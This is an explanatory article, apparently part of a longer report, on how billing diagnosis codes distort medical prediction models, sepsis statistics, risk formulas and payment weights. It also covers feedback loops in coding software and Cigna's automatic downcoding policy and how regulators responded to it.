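Medicare's risk formula overpays private plans partly because it treats a recorded diagnosis as if it were the patient's health. Many other users of medical records make the same assumption. A researcher who studies heart disease usually starts with people who have a heart-disease code. A developer who wants to predict strokes trains a model on each patient's earlier codes, with later stroke codes as the labels. Public statistics also rely on codes. *Sepsis-coded hospitalisations and associated costs in Australia*, for example, reports a rise from 18.6 to 51.3 sepsis-coded stays per 10,000 people, but a count of codes can't show how many of the additional patients had sepsis.

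### Models trained on sequences of codes

The newest disease models use codes as both inputs and labels. They work like language models, but predict the next medical event from a patient's history instead of the next word in a text.

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model, Delphi-2M, trained on data from 402,799 people in UK Biobank, a research project that recruited about half a million British volunteers between 2006 and 2010. Its vocabulary has 1,256 ICD-10 diagnoses, cut to their first three characters, plus death, sex, weight, smoking and drinking. Each diagnosis appears once per person, at the age when it was first recorded. The diagnoses come from family doctors, hospital admissions, cancer and death registers, and the volunteers themselves.

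The usual score for such models is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a person who gets the diagnosis above a person who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Delphi-2M averaged 0.76 for the next diagnosis in people outside its training data. On Danish registry data covering 1.9 million people, it scored 0.67 without retraining, compared with 0.69 on later UK Biobank records. A single blood test, haemoglobin A1c, predicted diabetes better than the model did.

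Epic trained its Comet models on far more data, as Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) describe in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*. The training set contained 115 billion events from 118 million patients at health systems that use Epic's software, between January 2012 and April 2025. The events include diagnosis codes, medication orders, results of the 1,000 most common laboratory tests and the 1,500 most common billed procedures, among them visit-level codes. The data exclude clinical notes. To estimate a patient's risk of a disease, Comet uses their history to generate, say, 60 possible versions of their next two years. If the disease code appears in six, the estimated risk is 10 percent. Across 78 tasks, the largest model generally matched or beat models built for a single task.

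Comet's test patients were a random tenth of the same population, from the same years, and the tests defined diseases largely by ICD-10-CM codes. A model that had learned how those hospitals code would do well on these tests even if it had learned little about illness. Waxler and colleagues leave tests on later years and on subgroups of patients to future work. The patient history given to Comet can also change when the patient's health has not, for example if a scribe moves visits from level 3 to level 4.

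### The probability of a code

For any illness and its code,

c = p × s + (1 − p) × f

where

- c is the probability that the patient gets the code
- p is the probability that the patient has the illness
- s is the probability that a patient with the illness gets the code
- f is the probability that a patient without it gets the code

A model trained on billing codes estimates how often patients receive a code, which can differ from how often they have the illness. Access to care and the quality of notes mostly affect the share of sick patients who are coded, because a patient who never sees a doctor gets no code. Payment can raise both that share and the share of patients without the illness who are coded for it.

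Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 women who give birth have acute blood-loss anaemia in each of two years, but the rate of its code, D62, doubles from the first year to the second. All figures in this example are invented.

| Per 1,000 births | Year 1 | Year 2, fuller coding | Year 2, false codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with the anaemia | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, coded D62 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
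| Other women coded D62 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| All D62 codes | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Share of codes that are correct | 100% | 100% | 50% |

A model trained in year 1 would predict half as many codes as hospitals assign in year 2, in either version.

If s and f are the same for every patient, a model trained on these codes can still rank patients correctly, even though it gets the size of the risk wrong. The formula becomes c = f + (s − f) × p, so c rises with p as long as s is larger than f. The ranking can be wrong when s varies between patients. For example, two women might each have a 10 percent chance of the anaemia and attend different hospitals, neither of which records false codes. If one hospital codes nine in ten cases and the other three in ten, a model that can recognise the hospital will give the women scores of 9 and 3 percent. A clinic that offered a follow-up blood test to everyone above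 5 percent would miss the second woman.

Delphi-2M learned differences in which records were available for each person. UK Biobank lacked some sources of records for some volunteers in some periods, so a person with no hospital data is missing all the diagnoses that only hospitals make. For diseases found only in hospital records, Delphi-2M predicted rates ten times higher, on average, in people who already had another hospital diagnosis. For septicaemia, which hospitals diagnose in 93 percent of cases, the predicted rate was eight times higher. Some of this difference is real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues think part of it reflects gaps in the data.

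### Sepsis: more codes, about as many cases

Sepsis, organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection, is the best-documented case of trends in codes differing from trends in illness. In *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals*, Rhee, Dantes and colleagues (2017) counted sepsis in two ways in the same hospitals from 2009 to 2014, using records of 7.8 million adult stays. One count used the codes for severe sepsis and septic shock. The other, made without codes, included stays with a blood culture, at least four days of antibiotics (fewer if the patient died or left for a hospice or another hospital), and signs of organ failure, such as a doubling of creatinine (a measure of kidney function) or the start of mechanical ventilation.

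| Change per year, 2009–2014 | Codes | Clinical criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Incidence | +10.3% | +0.6% (not significant) |
| Deaths in hospital, among cases | −7.0% | −3.3% |
| Deaths or discharges to a hospice, among cases | −4.5% | −1.3% (not significant) |

At 10.3 percent a year, the coded rate of sepsis rises by about 63 percent in five years. Part of this was because patients who met the clinical criteria became more likely to get one of the codes, but that increase, from 24.9 to 30.5 percent, would by itself raise the count by only about 22 percent. Many of the other new codes must have gone to patients who did not meet the criteria. Rhee and colleagues think hospitals were recognising milder cases, which would also explain why deaths among coded patients fell so fast. A researcher with only the claims data could have concluded that sepsis was spreading and that doctors were getting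 much better at treating it.

To check both methods, physicians read 510 charts without knowing how either had classified them. The codes identified 32 percent of true sepsis cases, and the clinical criteria identified 70 percent. Among patients flagged by the codes, 75 percent had sepsis, compared with 70 percent of those flagged by the criteria. Researchers can therefore reasonably use the codes to select a group of patients who mostly had sepsis, but the codes are a poor guide to whether sepsis is becoming more common.

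The clinical count of sepsis is not fully objective, because it depends on which tests doctors order. Rhee and colleagues decided in advance to leave lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply, out of their trend analysis because hospitals were testing for it increasingly often. With lactate included, the clinical count rose by 3.5 percent a year.

*Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, points to growing awareness of sepsis and to financial incentives to code more severe illness. The 2017 study did not measure how much each contributed. Counts based on codes can also drift downwards. According to *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong*, sepsis incidence rose by 2.8 percent a year from 2009 to 2018 when counted from clinical records, but fell by 2.9 to 4.0 percent a year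 when counted from codes.

### Spending as a stand-in for need

The label a model is trained to predict can mislead even if every insurance claim is correct. American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year.

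The model predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care for Black patients later cost $5,147 a year and care for white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, probably because they had more trouble getting care or less reason to trust it. With spending in place of a code in the formula, s was lower for Black patients. Because the model forecast spending accurately, it gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients.

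The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

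They also trained new models on the same data with different labels. When the label was total cost, Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group. The share was 21.0 percent when the label was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The new labels made the models somewhat less accurate at predicting spending. The highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs when the label was chronic conditions, compared with 16.5 percent when it was total cost. That loss of accuracy seems small for a programme meant to help sick people.

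The count of chronic conditions comes partly from diagnosis codes, so it would understate illness in patients who see doctors less often. But measurements that did not depend on coding also showed worse health in Black patients at equal scores, including higher blood pressure, worse control of diabetes and more severe anaemia.

Doctors who reviewed the scores did little to correct them. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who joined the programme, and would have made up 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores.

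### When the codes change under a model

Models also fail when coding changes after their training. For *AI Gone Astray* (2022), Yang, Karstens and colleagues approximated two commercial sepsis-warning tools from published lists of their inputs. They trained the models on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on later ones, using intensive-care records from the Boston hospital that supplies the MIMIC database. The version of Epic's tool included diagnosis codes for nine chronic conditions among its inputs, while the version of Dascena's used only age and vital signs such as heart rate. The table gives their AUCs.

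| Model and inputs | 2008–10 | 2011–13 | 2014–16 | 2017–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, Epic's inputs | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| The same without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Neural network, age and vital signs | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Simple regression, Epic's inputs | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| The same without diagnosis codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |

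The neural network had learned ICD-9 codes, which the hospital stopped using after October 2015, and by 2017 the model was barely better than chance. In a test that mixed patients from all years, the codes raised the AUC only from 0.783 to 0.787, which was not worth the risk. But the simple regression's performance fell by the same amount with or without codes, so something else had also changed. Staff were taking fewer samples early in a stay, which delayed the recorded start of sepsis from 9 to 12 hours on average. The actual products may have performed better, and a hospital could have retrained them.

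A model can still lose accuracy after the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 even when the old codes are translated into new ones. In *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023) used CMS's official tables to convert all the ICD-9 codes in a large set of insurance claims. They then trained a model on data up to the end of 2013 to predict heart failure and stroke in people with coronary artery disease. The model's accuracy slipped gradually, then dropped sharply between October and December 2015, when some categories of code roughly doubled in frequency. The codes also determined which patients counted as having heart failure or stroke, so the drop may come from the labels as well as the inputs.

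Coders don't determine whether a patient died, so predicting death isolates the effect of coding changes on a model's inputs. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) used 239,246 hospital admissions to train a separate model for each year from 2008 to 2019, then tested each model on all the other years. They grouped the codes into broad chapters that exist in both code lists, but the models still did best on years from their own side of the switch between lists. MIMIC's anonymised dates can be off by a year, which may make the break look sharper than it was, but grouping the data into three-year blocks gave the same result.

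Models seem to perform just as well when they are refitted to the new codes. *An administrative data merging solution for dealing with missing data* compared two models for predicting death, one fitted to ICD-9-CM data and the other to ICD-10 data, which scored 0.784 and 0.788. So the new codes are about as informative as the old ones, and performance drops because a model fitted to the old codes is used on data coded with the new ones.

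Most models may not need correcting for changes over time. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (2023) examined 242 outcomes between 2015 and 2020 and detected a shift in 9.7 percent of the prediction tasks. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021) found that a hospital's risk model did slightly worse in 2020–21 than in the previous year. It also describes a simple test of whether each input, such as a particular medication, appears more or less often than it did a year earlier. A hospital can run this test before any outcomes are known.

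The move to ICD-10 was at least easy to see, but hospitals adopt scribes and coding software at different times, so a developer who pools claims from many hospitals would see only a slow rise in some codes.

### Labels that do not come from the bill

Laboratory results and treatments are the obvious replacement for codes. A hospital could label a birth as anaemic if the woman's haemoglobin fell by a set amount, regardless of what her chart says. But staff don't test every woman after birth, and the women they do test are more likely to have bled heavily or felt faint. Rhee and colleagues counted missing results as normal, which is sensible for seriously ill patients but less so for people who rarely see a doctor. The lactate figures and the delayed sepsis in Boston show that these labels also drift when doctors change what they test for.

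Chart review can catch what both codes and tests miss, but it is slow and often imprecise. In *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review*, reviewers found sepsis in 4.1 percent of hospital patients in 2019, while 1.0 percent had an explicit sepsis code, so coders caught at most about a quarter of the cases. Rhee's team read 510 charts and estimated the share of cases that the clinical criteria found, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 53 to 92 percent. A corrected estimate of total cases would be 1.7 times as large at the lower end of that range as at the upper end.

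Reviewers often check only the patients who have a code, as researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center did for *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*. This removes false codes but misses suicide attempts that nobody coded. The same limit applies to *Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Modeling Approach*, which covers 3.7 million patients in five American health systems. Its labels are codes that clinicians had found to be right more than 70 percent of the time.

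A developer can also keep the flawed codes and adjust the training. Lee and colleagues gave more weight to earlier patients whose records resembled those from the three months after the switch. This raised the scores of four neural networks that predicted heart failure by only 0.002 to 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method can also treat a change in coding as a change in health. If a code has become more common only because coders use it more freely, the reweighting still favours earlier patients who had the illness.

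In noise-aware training, the model estimates p, the training procedure uses the formula and known values of s and f to convert p into c, and the penalty depends on how well c matches the recorded codes. For the two women with equal risks, this would correct the scores of 9 and 3 percent to 10 percent each. The values of s and f must come from a source other than the codes, usually a chart review, and must be right for each hospital and each group of patients. They also go out of date. If a scribe raises s at the second woman's hospital from 0.3 to 0.6, a model retrained on the new codes with the old value of s will put her chance of anaemia at 20 percent, although it is still 10.

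## When software-written codes become the next training data

A developer correcting a model for flawed codes needs to know how often coders miss codes or add them wrongly. Coding software makes these rates harder to measure, because its own errors pass through hospital bills into the records that train later versions. This happens with D62, an anaemia code.

1. The software reads a note that mentions a slightly low haemoglobin after a birth, and suggests D62.
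2. A coder accepts the suggestion, perhaps without rereading the note.
3. The hospital bills the code and the insurer pays, usually without looking at the chart.
4. The code enters the hospital's and the insurer's databases, where it looks exactly like a code that a coder chose unaided.
5. A developer trains the next version on these records, with D62 as the right answer for notes of this kind.

Later models also learn from omissions. If the software misses a woman's anaemia and the coder doesn't notice, the next version trains on her record as an example of a patient without anaemia.

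*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such effects, calls this a model feedback loop because earlier predictions influence the data used to train or test the model. In an outcome feedback loop, by contrast, the prediction leads to a decision that changes what happens to the person. A false D62 changes the woman's record but not her blood, so a coder can later check the chart and find the right answer.

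### Three rounds of retraining

Whether an early error grows depends mostly on how many false suggestions coders accept and how many charts somebody codes independently. In this example all the numbers are invented. A hospital has 1,000 births between one version of the software and the next, and 100 of the women have the anaemia. The first version suggests D62 for 80 of these women, a sensitivity of 80 percent, and for 20 of the others. The example also assumes that:

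- Coders accept every correct suggestion and a fixed share of the false ones, and never add a code that the software missed.
- For a random share of charts, coders who can't see the suggestions assign the codes from scratch and make no mistakes. Their codes replace the billed ones in the training data.
- Each new version reproduces the pattern of codes in the latest round of data, and also makes 10 new false suggestions of its own.

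The number of false suggestions in the next round is then

10 + (1 − share re-coded) × (share accepted) × (false suggestions in this round)

| False suggestions that coders accept | Charts re-coded | False suggestions, rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Long run | Anaemic women found, rounds 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 20, 30, 40 | Keeps rising | 80, 80, 80 |
| All | One in five | 20, 26, 31 | 50 | 80, 84, 87 |
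| Half | None | 20, 20, 20 | 20 | 80, 80, 80 |
| One in ten | One in five | 20, 12, 11 | 11 | 80, 84, 87 |

In the first row, the hospital bills 10 more D62 codes in every round, worth up to $5,810, although the women are no sicker. Its first-round total of 100 codes matches the true number of cases, so anyone who checked only the total would find nothing wrong. In the last row, the first version's errors are almost gone by the third round, and nearly all the remaining false suggestions are new.

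Stricter reviewers reduce the false codes but don't recover the 20 women whom the software missed. Only independent re-coding does that.

Real loops should usually move more slowly, because developers keep older records and coders add some missing codes. A system that looks codes up in the official list and has not been fine-tuned on past bills is mostly outside the loop. But developers who test such a system against billed codes will still tend to prefer versions whose codes match the old software's.

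Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a similar limit for datasets that gain m labels from people and k labels from a model in each round. If each training run adds at most δ to the bias, the total never exceeds δ × (m + k)/m. In the second row of the table, δ is 10 and people code one chart in five, so the limit is 50.

They also explain why some models add much more bias than others. Suppose coders assigned D62 to two-thirds of the notes containing a certain ambiguous phrase. Software that always picks the likelier answer would suggest D62 for all such notes, and if coders accepted the suggestions, the next training set would have D62 on all of them. Software that suggested it for a random two-thirds would preserve the original proportion, but few hospitals would want a program that treats identical notes differently. In their experiments, a skew in image labels stayed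 stable, while gender bias in descriptions of photographs and toxicity in generated text grew.

The proof assumes that the model affects only the labels, not the inputs. This assumption is reasonable when software codes notes written by doctors, but it fails when an ambient scribe drafts the notes, because re-coding a chart from its note won't correct a diagnosis that the scribe put in the note.

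### Medical models retrained on their own effects

The closest experiments in medicine concern predictions of death. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) used records of 31,269 intensive-care stays from MIMIC, a database of patients at a Boston hospital. They assumed that a doctor who trusts a false prediction of death moves the patient to palliative care, where the patient dies. In each round, they therefore relabeled such patients from survived to died and retrained the model.

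A model trained on the earliest two years of data and never updated did worse than one retrained every year on clean data, but better than one retrained on data that its own predictions had altered. When simulated doctors followed every prediction, the false positive rate (here, the share of survivors the model predicted would die) started at 20 percent and rose with each update. The AUC barely changed because the model still ranked patients in roughly the right order, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem.

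Doctors who followed only some of the predictions slowed the rise considerably. Retraining on only the past year's data, which works well when record systems change, was among the worst choices once the feedback loop was present.

Adam and colleagues proposed testing for such loops by checking whether the share of positive labels that a model would have predicted rises after a hospital starts using it. For coding software, this would mean measuring how often billed codes match what the software would suggest, before and after a hospital adopts it. A rise would show that the software influences coders, but it might do so by helping them find real diagnoses.

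The study's best remedy was to discard every record that the earlier model had predicted as positive. For D62, this would remove most of the true cases along with the false ones. Because the code is rare, a developer would probably have too few true cases left for training.

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), the follow-up study, added data on incomes and credit risk and tested networks of several sizes. On the hospital data, the cut-off chosen for the best initial F1 gave a false positive rate of 19 percent. A cut-off with a slightly lower F1 and a false positive rate of 9 percent gave better predictions over the long run. Coding vendors often advertise F1, so they may be choosing cut-offs that do worse after several rounds of retraining.

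Human correction limited deterioration more than a stricter cut-off did. When people corrected a random half of its errors, a model with a 20 percent false positive rate deteriorated less than an uncorrected model with a 10 percent rate. Random corrections catch some of the model's most confident errors, while a stricter cut-off removes only the borderline ones. But coders probably don't correct at random, since they are most likely to accept the errors that look plausible.

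Frequent updates did little extra harm if developers kept all the old data, but made the loop worse if developers discarded old records as new ones arrived. Cleaning the data afterwards was also hard. On the credit data, none of the methods for finding the altered labels did better than chance. Adam and colleagues recommend asking clinicians for their own opinion before they see the prediction, for a random fraction of patients. The equivalent in coding is the blind re-coding in the example above. They also warn that a silent trial, in which a model runs without anyone seeing its predictions, can't reveal this kind of loop. A hospital that tests coding software on old charts before buying it can't detect the loop that way either.

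A model's correct warning can also look false in the record if it leads to treatment and the patient survives. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023) simulated this effect with 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. At a fixed sensitivity of 90 percent, a model that predicted death lost between 9 and 39 percent of its specificity, the share of survivors it classified correctly, after a single retraining. This effect matters for models that predict illness from codes, but much less for coding software, because suggesting a correct diagnosis code rarely makes the diagnosis untrue.

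### When software learns from notes that software wrote

Model collapse is a more extreme form of the loop, in which a model trained on text written by earlier models gradually loses the variety of the original. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical records in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They trained a small language model, GPT-2, on 216,307 real radiology reports and had it write new ones. They then trained a fresh copy only on those reports, and repeated this until they had trained four generations on synthetic text. The vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200. By the last generation, masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sample.

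In a second experiment, the models wrote reports about real chest X-rays. This is closer to coding, where the patients are always real and only the labels come from software. The reports still converged on a few phrases, and the share that wrongly reassured the reader about an X-ray with a serious abnormality rose from 13 to 40 percent. Some of the other figures are doubtful. He and colleagues report that the last generation of models classed 95 percent of the images as normal and also found a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in 95 percent, but their count may have treated "no pneumothorax" as a finding.

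Both experiments excluded human correction, and He and colleagues say that contamination in real hospitals may be more gradual. Mixing in real reports greatly limited the rise in perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts real text. Perplexity started at about 5 and reached 212 after four generations without real reports, compared with 8.2 when a quarter of the reports in each round were real and 6.2 when three-quarters were. But the model trained on a quarter real reports still used only 43 different words in the reports it wrote. Using five times as many synthetic reports raised perplexity.

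*Who's afraid of synthetic data?* cites work that found the same difference between replacing and accumulating data as Adam and colleagues did. In that work, models collapsed when synthetic data replaced the real data, but could stay stable when developers kept the real data and added synthetic data to it.

Model collapse fits clinical coding only in part. Software that chooses from the official list always has every code available, but a code can still disappear from use. If the software's cut-off screens out every case of a rare disease and coders don't add the code, the next version has no cases to learn from. Payment can also push in the opposite direction. The reports in He's study drifted towards "normal", whereas a bias towards revenue adds severe diagnoses. A database could therefore lose codes for rare diseases while gaining codes for well-paid common ones.

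The nearest example in coding is a model that Cook and colleagues trained on synthetic notes. It agreed much better with automated labels than with experts. The study covered only one generation of training, so it can't show whether that gap would grow over further generations.

Shih (2026), in *Clinical Model Autophagy*, proposes that hospitals watermark text that AI helped to write, and keep a separate store of records written without AI for training and calibration. A watermark would not survive the step from note to code, because a code such as D62 has only three characters, so the database would need a separate field showing who or what proposed each code. A store of old human-coded records would not contain software's errors, but it would preserve decades of payment-driven coding and undercoding. Shih acknowledges a similar problem, that such a store could preserve old biases against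 some patients.

### Loops in real use

There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) reported that such feedback loops had been noted in predictive policing but not yet in health care. Adam and colleagues cite an analysis of the property website Zillow, which found that the site's price estimates amplified errors in house prices, particularly when the estimates were too high. Shih wrote in April 2026 that nobody had yet observed the predicted clinical damage at scale.

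Scotland has a national score that estimates each person's risk of emergency admission to hospital, and family doctors can see it. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* raises the possibility of a feedback loop, in which doctors who act on the third version of the score affect the training data for the fourth.

The conditions already exist for coding software to be trained on its own output. In the Kaohsiung trial, coders came to use AI for nearly all their summaries, so any later model trained on that hospital's codes will be trained partly on codes produced with earlier models. AI scribes may be in the same position. *The new narrative medicine* reports that Microsoft's DAX Copilot was trained on more than 10 million encounters, and asks what will happen as AI writes more of the notes. No published study appears to have followed a coding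 product through several versions trained on its own accepted codes.

### Payment weights learn from the same bills

Payment formulas are also models trained on codes. CMS re-estimates the DRG weights every year from claims about two years old, so hospitals that started adding a code in fiscal 2025 were paid extra for it at the old weights for two years before those claims affected the weights.

Suppose a payer uses claims from two hospitals to set a price for each group of births, equal to the group's average cost. Each hospital has 1,000 births a year, of which 100 correctly carry D62. The starting prices are the fiscal 2026 figures. Hospital A then buys software that adds D62 to another 200 births, while Hospital B changes nothing. The women in those 200 births have mild anaemia and cost $5,000 each to treat.

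| | Before | Hospital A adds codes | After the payer re-estimates prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price without a CC | $4,906 | $4,906 | $4,894 |
| Price with D62 | $5,487 | $5,487 | $5,244 |
| Hospital A: payments minus costs | $0 | +$116,200 | +$34,900 |
| Hospital B: payments minus costs | $0 | $0 | −$34,900 |

Both prices fall, because the 200 women cost more than the patients in the group they left and less than the patients in the group they joined. The difference between the two prices shrinks from $581 to $349, which weakens the incentive to add more D62 codes. But Hospital B now receives about $243 less for each of its 100 D62 patients, who are as ill as before. It can recover its loss by adding the code to its own mild cases. If it does so to the same extent as Hospital A, both hospitals break even again, and the database shows three times as many anaemia codes as before. Dai, Kvedar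 and Polsky expect late adopters of scribes to face the same kind of loss, because payers will already have lowered prices in response to earlier adopters' gains.

When hospitals earn more by coding more severe illness, Medicare doesn't automatically recover the money. It rescales its payment weights each year so that recalculating them doesn't change total payments, so the gain stays in the total, spread across all kinds of stay, until Medicare cuts the base rate, as it did after the 2008 reform.

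Medicare calculates its payment weights from its own claims. When a private insurer uses those weights to pay for births, a surge in D62 codes among the insurer's members barely changes the payment for that code, so the incentive to add it stays as strong as before.

CMS uses traditional Medicare's records to estimate the HCC coefficients, the amounts that each group of diagnoses adds to a risk score. The estimates therefore include codes that scribes add in traditional Medicare but not codes that a Medicare Advantage plan adds for its own members.

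In the earlier example, 100 of every 1,000 people had a disease, but doctors in traditional Medicare recorded it in only 60 of them, so Medicare overpaid a private plan that recorded all 100. If scribes led those doctors to record all 100 cases, the re-estimated formula would match the true costs of $8,000 per person plus $5,000 per case, and the overpayment would disappear.

But if the scribes also recorded the disease in 100 people who didn't have it, the addition per case would fall to $2,500. A plan with 1,000 members that recorded only the 100 real cases would then receive $8.25 million, which is $250,000 less than its members' care cost. A plan that also recorded 100 false cases would break even.

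## How insurers, courts and hospitals check the codes

Medicare's payment weights reflect a new coding habit about two years after the bills arrive. A private insurer can respond to a single claim within days by paying for a cheaper code than the doctor submitted. Every check compares the code with something else, such as the rest of the claim, the note, the patient's blood results or the recording of the visit, and the source used largely determines which errors the check can find.

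### Cigna's automatic downcoding

On October 1, 2025, the insurer Cigna began applying a policy called R49 to visits billed at level 4 or 5. It covers new patients (codes 99204 and 99205), established patients (99214 and 99215) and outpatient consultations (99244 and 99245).

1. Cigna identifies doctors who consistently bill higher levels than their peers. It uses 12 months of claims, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Cigna Clarifies Terms, Conditions of Its High-Level E/M Downcoding Policy*.
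2. When one of these doctors bills a high-level visit, Cigna compares the level with the main diagnosis and other information on the claim. Its examples of diagnoses that would not usually justify such a level are earache and sore throat, as Cantrell (2025) reports in *Cigna's downcoding policy gets pushback from physician groups*.
3. If the claim does not seem to support the level, Cigna pays for the level below.
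4. The doctor can then fax the medical records to Cigna and ask it to reconsider, and can appeal if it refuses.
5. A doctor with at least five reduced claims can ask for an exemption. Cigna reads the records for some of them and grants the request if at least 80 percent had the right level.

Cigna expected the policy to leave almost 99 percent of the clinicians in its network unaffected, including more than 97 percent of those who bill levels 4 and 5.

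The check costs little because nobody has to read the note before Cigna pays. A scribe's wording also can't affect it, whereas that wording is the weak point of any audit based only on the note. But the level of a visit depends on the doctor's decisions or time, and the claim contains neither. In *Cigna Intends to Unilaterally Downcode E/M Claims* (Gale, 2025), the president of the Texas Medical Association gives the example of a patient whose symptoms require a lot of work to rule out serious illness and who leaves with a simple diagnosis.

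The American Medical Association (AMA) made the same objection in a letter to Cigna in August 2025. It also complained that Cigna had not disclosed which data trigger a reduction, and that doctors would have to fax records to recover money they had already earned. The AMA thought reading the records of every visit would be wasteful for both sides, so it proposed that Cigna request records only from doctors whose coding differs greatly from their peers', and offer the others training.

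The exemption rule can leave a mostly accurate doctor worse off than an audit would. Suppose Cigna reduces 100 of a doctor's claims by $40 each, and 75 of them were coded at the right level. Cigna has withheld $4,000 but was entitled to only $1,000. Because the doctor's accuracy is below the 80 percent needed for an exemption, the reductions continue, and she has to contest them one at a time.

Comparison with peers also misses any change that affects all the peers equally. If scribes raised every cardiologist's visit levels by the same amount, none of them would become an outlier. Because the check relies on the diagnoses on the claim, a practice can pass more often by listing more diagnoses or more serious ones, which software makes easy. The insurer would then pay for the higher level, and the patients would look sicker to researchers who used the claims.

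### Maryland, California and the order of events

In March 2026 Maryland's insurance regulator fined Cigna $80,000 and ordered it to stop automatically reducing visit levels. Cigna had told the Texas association that it would review each claim individually. But according to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Consent Order* (2026), Cigna confirmed that it changed codes based only on its own assessment and left the doctor to send more information afterwards. Maryland law allows an insurer to pay a claim, refuse all or part of it with a reason, or ask for specific information.

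Cigna reprocessed the affected Maryland claims back to October 1, according to *Maryland orders Cigna to halt underpaying doctors or give cause* (Hille and Bazos, *Baltimore Sun*, 2026). Cigna said it would continue limited reviews of some claims there, and that the policy affects about 1 percent of the physicians in its national network. The regulator checked the state's other four largest insurers for the same practice and did not find it.

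According to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Bulletin 26-9* (2026), an insurer that reasonably believes a code is wrong may instead dispute the claim and request the records. If an audit has shown a pattern of wrong codes, the insurer may require the doctor to attach records to each claim. In both cases, someone reads the records before the payment changes.

The order of events matters because reading a record can cost more than the disputed sum. A reduced visit level typically costs a practice $15 to $75, according to Hardy (2026) in *Are payors downcoding your evaluation and management services?*, and an appeal often costs more. The nearest estimate of the paperwork cost comes from prior authorisation, in which an insurer approves a treatment in advance. Each exchange costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30, according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute's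 *Administrative AI* (2026). If a downcoding dispute costs about the same and $40 is at stake, an insurer that spends $45 on reading the record loses money even if every code it checks is wrong. A doctor who spends $25 on an appeal gains only if she wins more than five times in eight. Many wrong reductions will therefore stand under Cigna's policy, as will many wrong codes under Maryland's rule. An insurer can still profit from reading a sample of records if this discourages doctors from upcoding the rest.

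California's regulators have not made a final decision. Cigna suspended the policy there for health maintenance organisation plans from the first day, and in November 2025 it agreed to a 30-day pause for the preferred provider plans it insures itself, according to BenefitsPRO (2025). It kept offering the policy to employers that pay for their workers' care themselves and use Cigna only to process claims, because federal rather than state regulators oversee those plans. Becker's reported in *Anthem Blue Cross of California to halt E/M downcoding until March* that a similar Anthem policy, due in February 2026, was also on hold. In May 2026 the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations cited the California Medical Association's statement that automatic downcoding was still paused while the state reviewed it (*AB 2431*, 2026).

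That committee was considering a bill that would require a documented review of the clinical information before any reduction. State agencies estimated that enforcement would cost them a total of $2.5 million to $2.9 million a year. The committee moved the bill to its suspense file, where costly bills wait for a decision.

Other states have already legislated:

- Indiana requires insurers to tell doctors when they downcode a claim, according to the AMA's *State Advocacy Update* (2026).
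- Virginia requires a physician, physician assistant or advanced practice nurse to review each decision to downcode, according to Legilist's *SB 164* (2026).
- Illinois will prohibit downcoding based only on diagnosis codes from January 1, 2028, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Transparency in Downcoding Act*. Software may flag claims, but a person must make or review the decision.

The Illinois rule is weaker than it sounds. The reviewer has to consider the information the doctor included with the claim, which usually contains no medical records. A reviewer with relevant clinical experience must read the records only if the doctor disputes the decision. The Act also excludes self-insured employers' plans, which cover most Americans who get insurance through a large employer.

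### What appeals reveal

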